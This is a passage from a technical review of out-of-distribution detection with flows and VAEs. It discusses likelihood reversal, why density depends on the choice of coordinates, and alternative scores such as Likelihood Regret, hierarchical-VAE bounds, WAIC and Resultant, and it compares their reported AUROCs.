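So a flow can contain the information needed to tell two datasets apart even when its likelihood ranks them in the wrong order. The method's main weakness is that it flags images with large areas of constant color, even when they come from CIFAR-10, because the flow leaves visible patches of these areas in the noise.

The method does not carry over directly to a VAE, whose encoder compresses the image and has no exact inverse. A VAE's latent code has only about a hundred values to test, and even the latents of its own training images deviate from the prior.

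The same reversal occurs in brain recordings. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a flow on two-second segments from 19 electrodes and then altered the test recordings. Removing frequencies above 15 Hz, which smooths the signal, gave an AUROC of 0.016 for likelihood, 0.975 for typicality and 0.990 for Signal in the Noise. Subtler changes were harder to detect. Swapping two electrodes gave AUROCs of 0.607, 0.521 and 0.754, in the same order.

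### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density would be an unreliable criterion even with a perfect model and few dimensions. A recorded input is only one of many possible descriptions of an object. For an invertible map f from one description to another, the densities are related by

> p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x, and stretching spreads the same probability over a larger volume. In one dimension, the denominator is just |f′(x)|.

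Suppose a pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. A camera could store x itself, its square or its fourth power, and each stored value would contain exactly the same information:

| Stored value | Density for a dark pixel, x = 0.2 | Density for a bright pixel, x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 12.5 | 0.62 |

The dark pixel looks more anomalous with x, while the bright pixel looks more anomalous with x⁴. With x², the distribution is uniform, so a density threshold cannot distinguish any two inputs and a typicality test accepts every input.

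Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. An invertible map that changes only one coordinate can make the density equal, at every point, to any continuous score that stays above some positive number. In two or more dimensions, another map can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the distribution unchanged. We therefore can't determine which inputs are anomalous just from knowing that a model's latents follow a standard normal distribution.

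They also give an example in ordinary color coordinates. Nearly all the pixels in an image are close to black, and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but they occupy a color range only a thousandth the size of the dark range, so they have the same density as the dark pixels. A density threshold would instead flag a slightly lighter shade of black.

From this they derive the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's result should not change under any continuous invertible change of coordinates. Reviewers for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. appliedAI TransferLab sides with the reviewers and gives an example in which scientists know that a particle's state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where the density is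 half as high. They want to find that interval but can only measure what fraction of other particles have a lower state. These fractions are uniformly distributed wherever the interval is, so the measurements cannot reveal it. A detector that obeys the principle must give the same result when it is given the states directly, even though the interval is then easy to find.

The objection to the principle is correct, because a good choice of coordinates can reflect real knowledge about which inputs are similar. But it does not show that density is meaningful in whatever coordinates the data arrive in. Both sides agree that a density threshold needs a justification specific to the representation. They also agree that a ratio p(x)/q(x), where q is a background distribution, does not depend on the coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels. However, using the ratio requires choosing q,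 which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

The argument applies directly only to VAEs that output a density. With a categorical decoder, relabeling the pixel values does not change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not directly apply to discrete data, although the choice of discretization is also arbitrary. The choice of coordinates alone therefore cannot explain the reversal in Xiao and colleagues' categorical VAE.

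### The case for blaming the models

Zhang and colleagues defend low density as a criterion. They argue that nobody would expect to sample an image of a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples. If so, these images lie outside the distribution's support, the region where it has any probability. Their true density is then zero in every coordinate system, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong.

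A model can assign higher probability to OOD images than to in-distribution ones and still fit the training distribution almost perfectly. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and there are 10,000 OOD images that it never produces. A model that spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the OOD images gives each of them a probability of 10⁻⁶, which leaves 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ for each in-distribution image. Every OOD image now scores higher than every in-distribution one, yet the average log-likelihood of in-distribution images has fallen by only 0.01 nats. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect and lowers the average by only 0.0001 nats. Neither measuring the test likelihood nor inspecting generated samples would reveal the error.

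The 2018 Glow results give a rough idea of the scale for real images. The model trained on SVHN averaged 2.06 BPD on new house numbers, or about 6,330 bits per image, which suggests there are at most about 2⁶³³⁰ typical house-number images. The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave each one a probability of about 2⁻⁷³⁴⁰, so their total probability would be at most about 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰, and that model would almost never generate one. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account and the typicality account equally well.

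A PixelCNN++ can separate two datasets if trained to do so, as Kirichenko and colleagues had found for flows. With ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, it had an AUROC of 0.097 for detecting MNIST. When Zhang and colleagues also trained it to give MNIST digits low likelihoods, the AUROC rose to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of new clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. But this training required examples of the OOD images.

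Zhang and colleagues also argue that overlapping supports would have implausible consequences, one being that no detector could be perfect. This is true, but it is a weak objection because the error can be negligible. In the earlier Gaussian example, where training values have variance 1 and OOD values have variance 0.25, the two distributions overlap everywhere. But the squared lengths cluster around 3,072 for training images and 768 for OOD images, with standard deviations of about 78 and 20, so a test based on length would practically never make a mistake.

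Another consequence is that a worse model could be a better detector. In one experiment, a pretrained Glow served as the true distribution, and a second Glow was trained on 40,000 of its samples. With CelebA as the OOD set, the true model had an AUROC of 0.96 and the copy 0.98, although the copy modeled the samples less well (3.67 versus 3.45 bits per dimension). This seems odd only if we assume that density is the ideal score.

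Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the photographs would make their density positive everywhere, so the supports would overlap. This refutes the claim that the supports are strictly separate, but the distributions could still barely overlap in practice. If the noise had a standard deviation of one brightness level and a house number differed from the nearest photograph by 20 levels in every pixel value, the log of the density contributed by that photograph would be about 614,000 nats lower at the house number than at the photograph itself. Zhang and colleagues concede that the assumption of separate supports cannot be tested.

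### No test detects everything

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every single-input test does no better than chance against some alternative distributions, even if it uses the exact training distribution. A test reduces each input x to a number φ(x), and normally many inputs share the same number. The proof constructs a different distribution by making some of the inputs that share a value more common and others rarer, while keeping the total frequency of each value the same. The test then flags inputs from both distributions at the same rate for any threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5.

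For example, samples from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution can be moved onto a diagonal line through the center without changing their distance from the center. The samples then form a line instead of a round cloud, but each keeps the same log-density. Neither a log-density test nor the typicality test, which depends only on log-density, can detect the change. A test that compares the two coordinates would easily detect it, but would miss other changes.

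A detector therefore needs some assumption about the OOD inputs. If their distribution q were known, the ratio q(x)/p(x) would detect the most OOD inputs at any given false alarm rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) use this in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to identify a case in which density alone is optimal. If OOD inputs are uniformly distributed, q(x) is constant, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by low density, and no other score can have a higher AUROC.

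In pixel space, a uniform distribution produces random noise, which is exactly what the VAE likelihoods detected with an AUROC of 1. House numbers and digits are nothing like uniform. Järve and colleagues therefore tried a different space, the features that a ResNet-18 image classifier computes just before its final layer. They trained a diffusion model on these features and calculated log-likelihoods from it. The AUROCs below are averages over OOD sets that are similar to the training data ("near") or clearly different ("far"):

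| Trained on | OOD sets | Feature likelihood | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.939 |

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.933, so the reversal disappeared. On ImageNet-200, the likelihood was barely better than chance for near-OOD sets. A simple Gaussian fitted to the same features did better there, with AUROCs of 0.709 and 0.772, which suggests that the diffusion model estimated the density poorly. The experiment supports using features instead of pixels, but it does not test whether OOD inputs are uniform in the feature space.

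Classifier features also discard information that a detector may need. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. Even a perfect density model of those features could not separate inputs that the classifier maps to the same features. Li and colleagues also found that the most useful feature directions differ between OOD sets, so selecting directions for one set made detection worse on others.

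### Which disputes evidence could settle

Whether the center of a Gaussian counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) is a matter of definition, as is whether a detector must ignore changes of coordinates, or whether an input from a foreign source counts as OOD if the training distribution could also have produced it. These questions can be settled by considering what the detector is for, but not by measuring p(x). Bomatter and Gouk offer a practical standard by measuring whether detection prevents errors in a clinical classifier. The classifier distinguished normal from abnormal brain recordings with 80.5% accuracy, which fell to 67.5% when half of the recordings had the wrong sampling rate. With Signal in the Noise set to a 1% false alarm rate, the system answered about half of the cases and was right in 80.7% of those it answered. By this standard, the altered recordings were worth flagging regardless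 of their density.

It is a factual question whether the true distribution of CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a high density, but nobody can calculate that density. Detection results cannot settle the question either, because a two-sided test should help equally whether OOD images truly have high densities or a model wrongly assigns them high densities.

Wang and colleagues got around this by training a VAE on CIFAR-10, treating it as the true distribution, and training other models on 80,000 images it generated. They made outliers by setting half of the latent code to zero, which gave images with a higher density under the true model. A PixelCNN++ reproduced this difference fairly well, but an energy-based model largely obscured it, even though models of that type had seemed to handle OOD images better in earlier work. A model that gives outliers low densities is therefore not necessarily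 more accurate.

Those outliers had high true densities by design. A test of the misestimation account would need a true distribution that gives the OOD images low densities, such as the PixelCNN++ that Zhang and colleagues trained to suppress digits. Researchers could generate clothing images from it and train an ordinary model on them. If the new model again gave digits higher likelihoods than clothing, ordinary training would have created a reversal absent from the true distribution. If it did not, misestimation would become a less convincing explanation for that pair of datasets. If the new model were a VAE, estimating log p(x) as well as the ELBO would also show how much of the error comes from its decoder and how much from its approximate posterior.

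## Scores proposed in place of the raw ELBO

Researchers have proposed many scores that use a VAE without thresholding its raw ELBO. Most subtract a second quantity from the ELBO so that log p(x), or the part of it that favors simple images, cancels. Others use the parts of the ELBO separately, or measure how closely the results of several models match on an input.

### Likelihood Regret

Likelihood Regret, the score that Xiao and colleagues proposed, is roughly the amortization gap of a single input, which should be larger for foreign images. It measures how much the ELBO rises when the best Gaussian for that input, q*, replaces the trained encoder's q:

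> Regret(x) = ELBO with q* − ELBO with q

Both ELBOs use the same decoder, so they contain the same log p(x), which cancels. A tendency for log p(x) to be higher for simple images therefore has no direct effect on the score.

The published algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate log p(x) by importance weighting with the trained encoder.
2. Copy the encoder and run 100 optimization steps on the copy, raising the ELBO of this one input while the decoder stays fixed.
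3. Estimate log p(x) again with the copy, and subtract the first estimate.

A cheaper variant leaves the encoder alone and optimizes only the mean and standard deviation it outputs, for 300 steps.

With enough samples, both of this algorithm's importance-weighted estimates would converge to log p(x) regardless of the encoder, and the regret of every image would be zero. The score works only because a limited number of samples leaves some of the encoder's error in the estimates.

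Xiao and colleagues obtained these AUROCs with the VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The last column belongs to a rival score, the background ratio:

| OOD images | Likelihood | Regret, encoder | Regret, mean and deviation | Background ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.792 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.074 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.807 |
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.843 | 0.265 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
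| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.447 |
| Constant | 0.258 | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.470 |
| Noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.922 | 1 |

Regret removes every reversal in the table. The MNIST result suggests that the encoder makes larger errors on foreign images even when they are very simple. Detection is still far from reliable on natural photographs. A threshold that catches 80% of the SVHN images also flags 18% of the CIFAR-10 images, and one that catches 80% of the LSUN images flags 46% of the CIFAR-10 images.

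For VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, regret reached an AUROC of at least 0.988 on all seven OOD sets. For VAEs trained on SVHN, regret detected CIFAR-10 less well than the plain likelihood did (0.924 versus 0.982). Using a larger network with four times as many channels also lowered regret's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.875 to 0.79. Xiao and colleagues found that their large VAEs overfitted, which raises the regret of new in-distribution images.

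The decoder has to stay fixed. When Xiao and colleagues optimized the encoder and decoder together, the AUROC fell to 0.195 on SVHN, 0.322 on constant images and 0.002 on noise. They attribute this to the whole network's ability to overfit any single image, in-distribution or not. The results fit this explanation well. If the adapted network reproduced every image almost perfectly, the likelihood estimate after optimization would be about the same for all of them, and the regret would be roughly a constant minus log p(x). It would then rank images as the likelihood does, and the AUROC of 0.195 on SVHN is close to the likelihood's 0.193. Noise is the exception, probably because 100 steps are too few for the network to memorize it, so its likelihood estimate rises little.

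### Subtracting a background model

The background ratio, which a group led by Jie Ren proposed in 2019, uses a second model to cancel whatever is common to most images. As Xiao and colleagues implemented it, the second VAE trains on the same images after random values have replaced 10% to 30% of the pixels. This destroys much of the content but leaves the general statistics of the background. The score is

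> log p(x) under the main model − log p(x) under the background model

As in the complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues, the dataset's entropy cancels from the average score.

The method works well with PixelCNN. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) quotes an AUROC of 0.930 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With a VAE, the method reached only 0.265. Xiao and colleagues argue that the ratio depends on how well each model predicts single pixels, whereas a VAE's short latent code smooths out the background in both models. The ratio still reached 0.924 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST.

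The complexity correction fails on noise whether the VAE is trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The AUROC for noise was 0.03 to 0.05 with the VAE trained on CIFAR-10. With the VAE trained on SVHN, it was 0.235 using PNG and 0.105 using JPEG2000. The correction can also fail with an exact likelihood, as when a Glow trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 with a corrected AUROC of only 0.518.

### Resampling the low-level latents

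Havtorn and colleagues use a hierarchical VAE, a single model with several layers of latents. The lowest layer, z₁, feeds the decoder directly. The top layer has a fixed prior, and the prior of every other layer depends on the layer above it. They argue that the lower layers of such a model encode generic details such as edges, which are much the same in any image, while the upper layers encode content.

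To support this account, they trained one model on Fashion-MNIST and another on MNIST, gave both the same images, and compared the features inside the two encoders. The features correlated strongly in the early layers and less in the later ones. The Fashion-MNIST model also reconstructed digits surprisingly well. When it used only its upper latents and filled in the lower ones from the prior, its reconstructions of digits looked like clothing. In a similar test on portraits, a man's sunglasses first became ordinary glasses and then disappeared.

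The lower layers have most of the influence on the ELBO because they have the most latent coordinates, and the KL regularizer sums over every coordinate. In the grayscale model, the lowest layer has 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 coordinates and the two upper layers have 16 and 8. Havtorn and colleagues also argue mathematically that low-level features dominate even the exact likelihood, but their argument assumes that no layer is larger than the one below it, counting the image as the bottom layer. Their own models break this assumption, since the 1,568 coordinates in the lowest layer are twice the number of pixels in the image.

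The score compares the ELBO with a second bound that ignores what the encoder found in the lowest k layers. Write z_low for those layers and z_high for the rest. The likelihood is

> p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z_low|z_high) p(z_high) dz

Multiplying and dividing by q(z_high|x) turns the integral into an average. The average draws z_high from the encoder and then z_low from its prior given z_high:

> log p(x) = log E{ p(x|z) p(z_high) / q(z_high|x) }

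The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm inside gives a lower bound:

> B_k(x) = E{ log[ p(x|z) p(z_high) / q(z_high|x) ] }

With k = 0 this is the ordinary ELBO. Like the ELBO, B_k equals log p(x) minus a KL divergence from the distribution that supplied the latents to the true posterior. Subtracting one bound from the other therefore cancels log p(x):

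> ELBO(x) − B_k(x) = KL( p(z_low|z_high) q(z_high|x) ‖ p(z|x) ) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

A large difference means the low-level details differ from those the model predicts from the image's high-level content. Replacing the ELBO with an importance-weighted estimate shrinks the last term toward zero.

The averages, in BPD, show how the subtraction works:

| Trained on | Images | Ordinary bound | B₁ | B₂ | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 |
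|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.579 | 0.056 | 0.159 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.74 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 14.1 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.62 | 10.2 | 64.0 | 7.6 | 61.4 |

Digits start out more likely than clothing, but their likelihood falls about five times as much when the model has to predict the lowest latents. For the photographs, the order is still wrong at k = 1, where the CIFAR-10 images have the higher average score, and is right only from k = 2.

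With this score, the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST rose from the ELBO's 0.268 to 0.984. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 0.083 to 0.811, and BIVA, a larger model with ten layers, reached 0.891. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.992 to 0.939. These figures use the best k for each OOD dataset, which a developer could not know in advance. For practical use, Havtorn and colleagues suggest computing the score for every k and flagging an input if any value is unusual, but an ordinary image can then cause a false alarm at any k.

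They also say that the score would probably fail if the OOD images differed only in low-level statistics. A change of medical scanner may cause such a difference.

### Dividing latents among the layers

The size of each layer is another choice that affects this score. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, fix a total budget of b dimensions for N layers and make each layer r times the size of the one below:

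> size of layer i = b · (1 − r) · rⁱ⁻¹ / (1 − rᴺ)

The top layers have too little room to describe the content when r is small, and room for irrelevant detail when it is large. Three-layer models were trained with r at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and scored with Havtorn and colleagues' method at k = 2. The best ratio was 0.75 for Fashion-MNIST (layer sizes of 14, 10 and 8), 0.5 for MNIST (18, 9 and 5) and 0.25 for CIFAR-10 (170, 43 and 11). These models beat models with the layer sizes that Havtorn and colleagues had used, as well as models whose layers grew or stayed the same size toward the top.

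Williamson and colleagues also prove that a best ratio exists, but the proof assumes that each layer's usefulness is a continuous function of its size, so it doesn't show how to find that ratio. They found it by testing on OOD datasets. For each training set, nearly the same ratio was best on all the OOD sets they compared, which suggests that a developer could tune r on one known OOD set and use it for others.

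The budget may not have been fixed. The grayscale budget of 32 is the sum of Havtorn and colleagues' layers of 8, 16 and 8, but the first 8 counts channels at each of 196 positions. If Williamson and colleagues kept that layout, raising the first layer from 8 to 14 channels added 1,176 latent coordinates, and part of the improvement could come from the larger model.

### Keeping the statistics apart

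Combining the terms of the ELBO can hide evidence that each term contains. Suppose a typical image has a reconstruction term of −100 and a KL regularizer of 20, which gives an ELBO of −120. An out-of-distribution image with a reconstruction term of −80 and a KL regularizer of 40 has the same ELBO, even though both terms are unusual.

Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, therefore record three numbers on the way to the likelihood:

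- the distance between the image and its reconstruction
- the length of the encoder's mean vector
- the length of the encoder's vector of standard deviations

The method computes these numbers for the training images and fits a simple outlier detector to them, such as COPOD, which combines how far each number lies in the tails of its distribution. The numbers cannot cancel each other out, and an unusually low value can count against an image as much as a high one. The detector can therefore flag a latent near the empty center of the prior, which the KL regularizer scores as normal.

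Using the same small VAE architecture as Xiao and colleagues, with a training objective modified to gather the latents in a shell, they reached these AUROCs:

| Trained on | OOD images | ELBO | Three statistics with COPOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, flipped left to right | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, flipped upside down | 0.56 | 0.61 |
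| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The score corrects the reversal on SVHN without performing worse in the opposite direction. It remains close to chance on mirrored photographs, but a mirrored photograph of a dog is arguably still an ordinary photograph of a dog. The weak result on CIFAR-100 matters more because its categories differ from those in the training data.

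Huang and colleagues also prove that most OOD images must differ from familiar ones in either their latents or their reconstruction error, provided that the encoder does not map very different images to the same place or the decoder does not change too abruptly. The size of the difference depends on constants that describe how much the two networks stretch or merge distances. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these constants are hard to determine, so the theorem explains why the method can work but does not guarantee that it will work for a particular VAE.

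### Disagreement between models

Several models trained on the same data should agree about familiar images, where the data constrain them, and may disagree elsewhere. Choi and colleagues turned this idea into a score based on WAIC, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. They train an ensemble of models and compute

> WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models

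A low score indicates an out-of-distribution input. The score is the average log-likelihood across models minus its variance, so when an out-of-distribution input has the higher average, its variance must be large enough to offset the difference. Under Xiao and colleagues' VAE, SVHN outscored CIFAR-10 by 1,040 nats. To offset that gap, the log-likelihoods of an SVHN image would need a standard deviation of at least 32 nats between models. The choice of unit can also change the ranking, because converting from nats to bits multiplies the average by 1.44 but the variance by 2.08.

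Results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN vary widely with the type of model. Havtorn and colleagues quote 1.000 for five Glows and 0.628 for five PixelCNNs. Li and colleagues measured 0.943 for five VAEs while testing their own score, Resultant.

A Bayesian VAE obtains its models by treating the decoder's weights as uncertain and sampling sets of weights that are plausible given the training data, whereas the HMC methods described earlier sample latents for one input. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) samples the weights with a version of HMC that works on small batches of training data and uses the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood. The sampled decoders can share one encoder or have one each.

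For M sampled models, their score is

> D(x) = 1 / Σ wₘ²

where wₘ is the likelihood of x under model m divided by the sum over all models. D equals M if all the models give x the same likelihood, and falls toward 1 if a single model explains x far better than the rest. A low D therefore marks a foreign input. Multiplying all the likelihoods by the same factor leaves D unchanged, so it measures only disagreement, whereas WAIC also keeps the level of the likelihood.

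D may be too sensitive for large images. If five models give a photograph log-likelihoods of −8,800, −8,803, −8,806, −8,809 and −8,812, D falls to 1.10, although these values differ by little more than 0.1%. D can separate familiar from unfamiliar images only if the models' log-likelihoods for each familiar image are within a few nats of each other. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato report that their approach clearly outperformed earlier methods on the common benchmarks.

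In *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, Glazunov and Zarras (2022) compare this sampler with two ways of getting decoder weights that take less computation. One learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. The other fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through, and needs no separate sampling procedure. They tested WAIC, D, the average likelihood and a typicality test on the resulting models, and report that two simple scores of their own outperformed all four.

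All these methods assume that models disagree about foreign inputs, so they could fail where every model makes the same mistake. Lu and colleagues found that quite different models rank images in a similar order, with simple images first, which is a reason to expect some shared mistakes.

### Never worse than the likelihood

Most of these scores are somewhat less accurate than the likelihood where the likelihood already works, as Likelihood Regret and the hierarchical score are when the training set is SVHN. Li and colleagues argue that a new score should always match or beat the likelihood, a property they call incremental effectiveness. They require the gap between a score's averages on in-distribution and OOD data to be at least as large as the likelihood's.

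This requirement is too weak as a formal test. Doubling every log-likelihood doubles the gap, so it meets the requirement wherever the likelihood works, but it doesn't change the AUROC. The AUROCs in both directions are a better check.

Resultant keeps the ELBO and makes two repairs:

> S(x) = E_q{ log p(x|z) } − KL( q(z|x) ‖ q̂(z) ) + c · C(x)

The first proposed score replaces the prior in the KL term with q̂(z), a distribution that a recurrent network learns from the training latents after the VAE is trained. This should penalize out-of-distribution inputs whose latents fall in regions where the prior density is high but there are few training latents.

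The second is a correction for entropy, C(x), based on how many singular values (components of the image treated as a matrix) are needed to reproduce the image to a set accuracy. With n for that number and n₀ for a reference value from the training set,

> C(x) = n/n₀ if n < n₀, and 2 − n/n₀ otherwise

C is highest for images of typical complexity and falls for both simpler and more complex ones. Noise is therefore penalized here, unlike in the complexity correction.

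The factor c scales the correction so that its average on familiar data cancels the average of the other two terms. For a VAE like Xiao and colleagues', the average correction would be roughly 8,800 nats. An image half as complex as the reference would lose about 4,400 nats, several times SVHN's advantage. For pairs that differ this much in complexity, the complexity measure probably determines most of the ranking.

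Li and colleagues compared the scores on VAEs in both directions. Each column gives the training set first and the OOD set second:

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.249 | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.077 | 0.999 |
| Likelihood Regret | 0.855 | 0.967 | 0.705 | 0.349 | 0.948 |
| Background ratio | 0.298 | 0.961 | 0.678 | 0.246 | 0.979 |
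| Complexity correction, PNG | 0.757 | 0.990 | 0.759 | 0.732 | 0.993 |
| Hierarchical score | 0.891 | 0.984 | 0.401 | 0.523 | 0.642 |
| WAIC, five VAEs | 0.943 | 0.866 | 0.455 | 0.659 | 0.969 |
| New prior only | 0.396 | 0.897 | 0.695 | 0.244 | 0.999 |
| Entropy correction only | 0.878 | 0.341 | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.999 |
| Resultant | 0.945 | 0.992 | 0.756 | 0.883 | 0.999 |

Each repair works on one of the two standard dataset pairs and fails on the other, so Resultant needs both repairs. It matched or beat the likelihood on every pair in Li and colleagues' main comparison, but it is still a poor detector on some of them. For models trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 0.395 to 0.530 on traffic signs and from 0.531 to 0.630 on scenes from the SUN collection.

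### Tuning and computation

None of these scores needs OOD examples by definition, unlike the negative sampling described earlier. All of them involve choices and extra work:

| Score | Main choices | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood Regret | Number and size of optimization steps | About 0.3 seconds of optimization per image |
| Background ratio | Share of pixels to randomize, strength of weight decay | A second VAE and a second likelihood estimate |
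| Hierarchical score | k and the size of each layer | Several passes per image |
| Three statistics | Latent size and type of outlier detector | One pass per image |
| WAIC and D | Number of models and how to obtain them | One likelihood estimate per model |
| Resultant | Reference complexity n₀ | A learned prior and a search over singular values |

Likelihood Regret takes 0.3 seconds per image, or about 50 minutes for 10,000 images. Havtorn and colleagues point out that it is hard to compute in batches because each image needs its own optimization. Their own score is easy to compute in batches, but training on one graphics card took two days for the smaller model and a week for BIVA.

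These scores are often tuned on OOD examples. Havtorn and colleagues picked k by its AUROC on each OOD set, and Williamson and colleagues chose the layer sizes in the same way. For the background ratio, Xiao and colleagues tried three proportions of randomized pixels and kept the best, but they do not say how they judged it. Havtorn and colleagues object that the ratio's inventors had tuned it on a known OOD dataset. A developer without such examples will probably get somewhat worse results than those published.

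### The same few dataset pairs

Flagging the images with the smallest PNG files detects SVHN as OOD against CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.923, without using a model. This beats Likelihood Regret and the hierarchical score, but the method fails when the OOD images are more complex than the training images.

A small change in the training set can also overturn a result. In Li and colleagues' tests, Likelihood Regret detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.855 when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, but 0.349 when it was trained on the similar CIFAR-100.

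Even on identical pairs, the published figures disagree:

- The PNG complexity correction detects CIFAR-10 on a VAE trained on SVHN with an AUROC of 0.524 according to Xiao and colleagues and 0.993 according to Li and colleagues.
- For the hierarchical score on the same pair, Havtorn and colleagues report 0.939 and Li and colleagues 0.642. Huang and colleagues list 0.99, which matches Havtorn and colleagues' result for the plain ELBO.
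- The uncorrected baseline for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST is 0.201 in Xiao and colleagues' tests and 0.87 in Huang and colleagues', although both use the same architecture.

These discrepancies are much larger than the few hundredths that separate the best scores, and could come from differences in observation model, training and tuning. Ranking those scores would require testing them on the same trained VAEs, with settings fixed before anyone sees the OOD data, and on many more dataset pairs in both directions.
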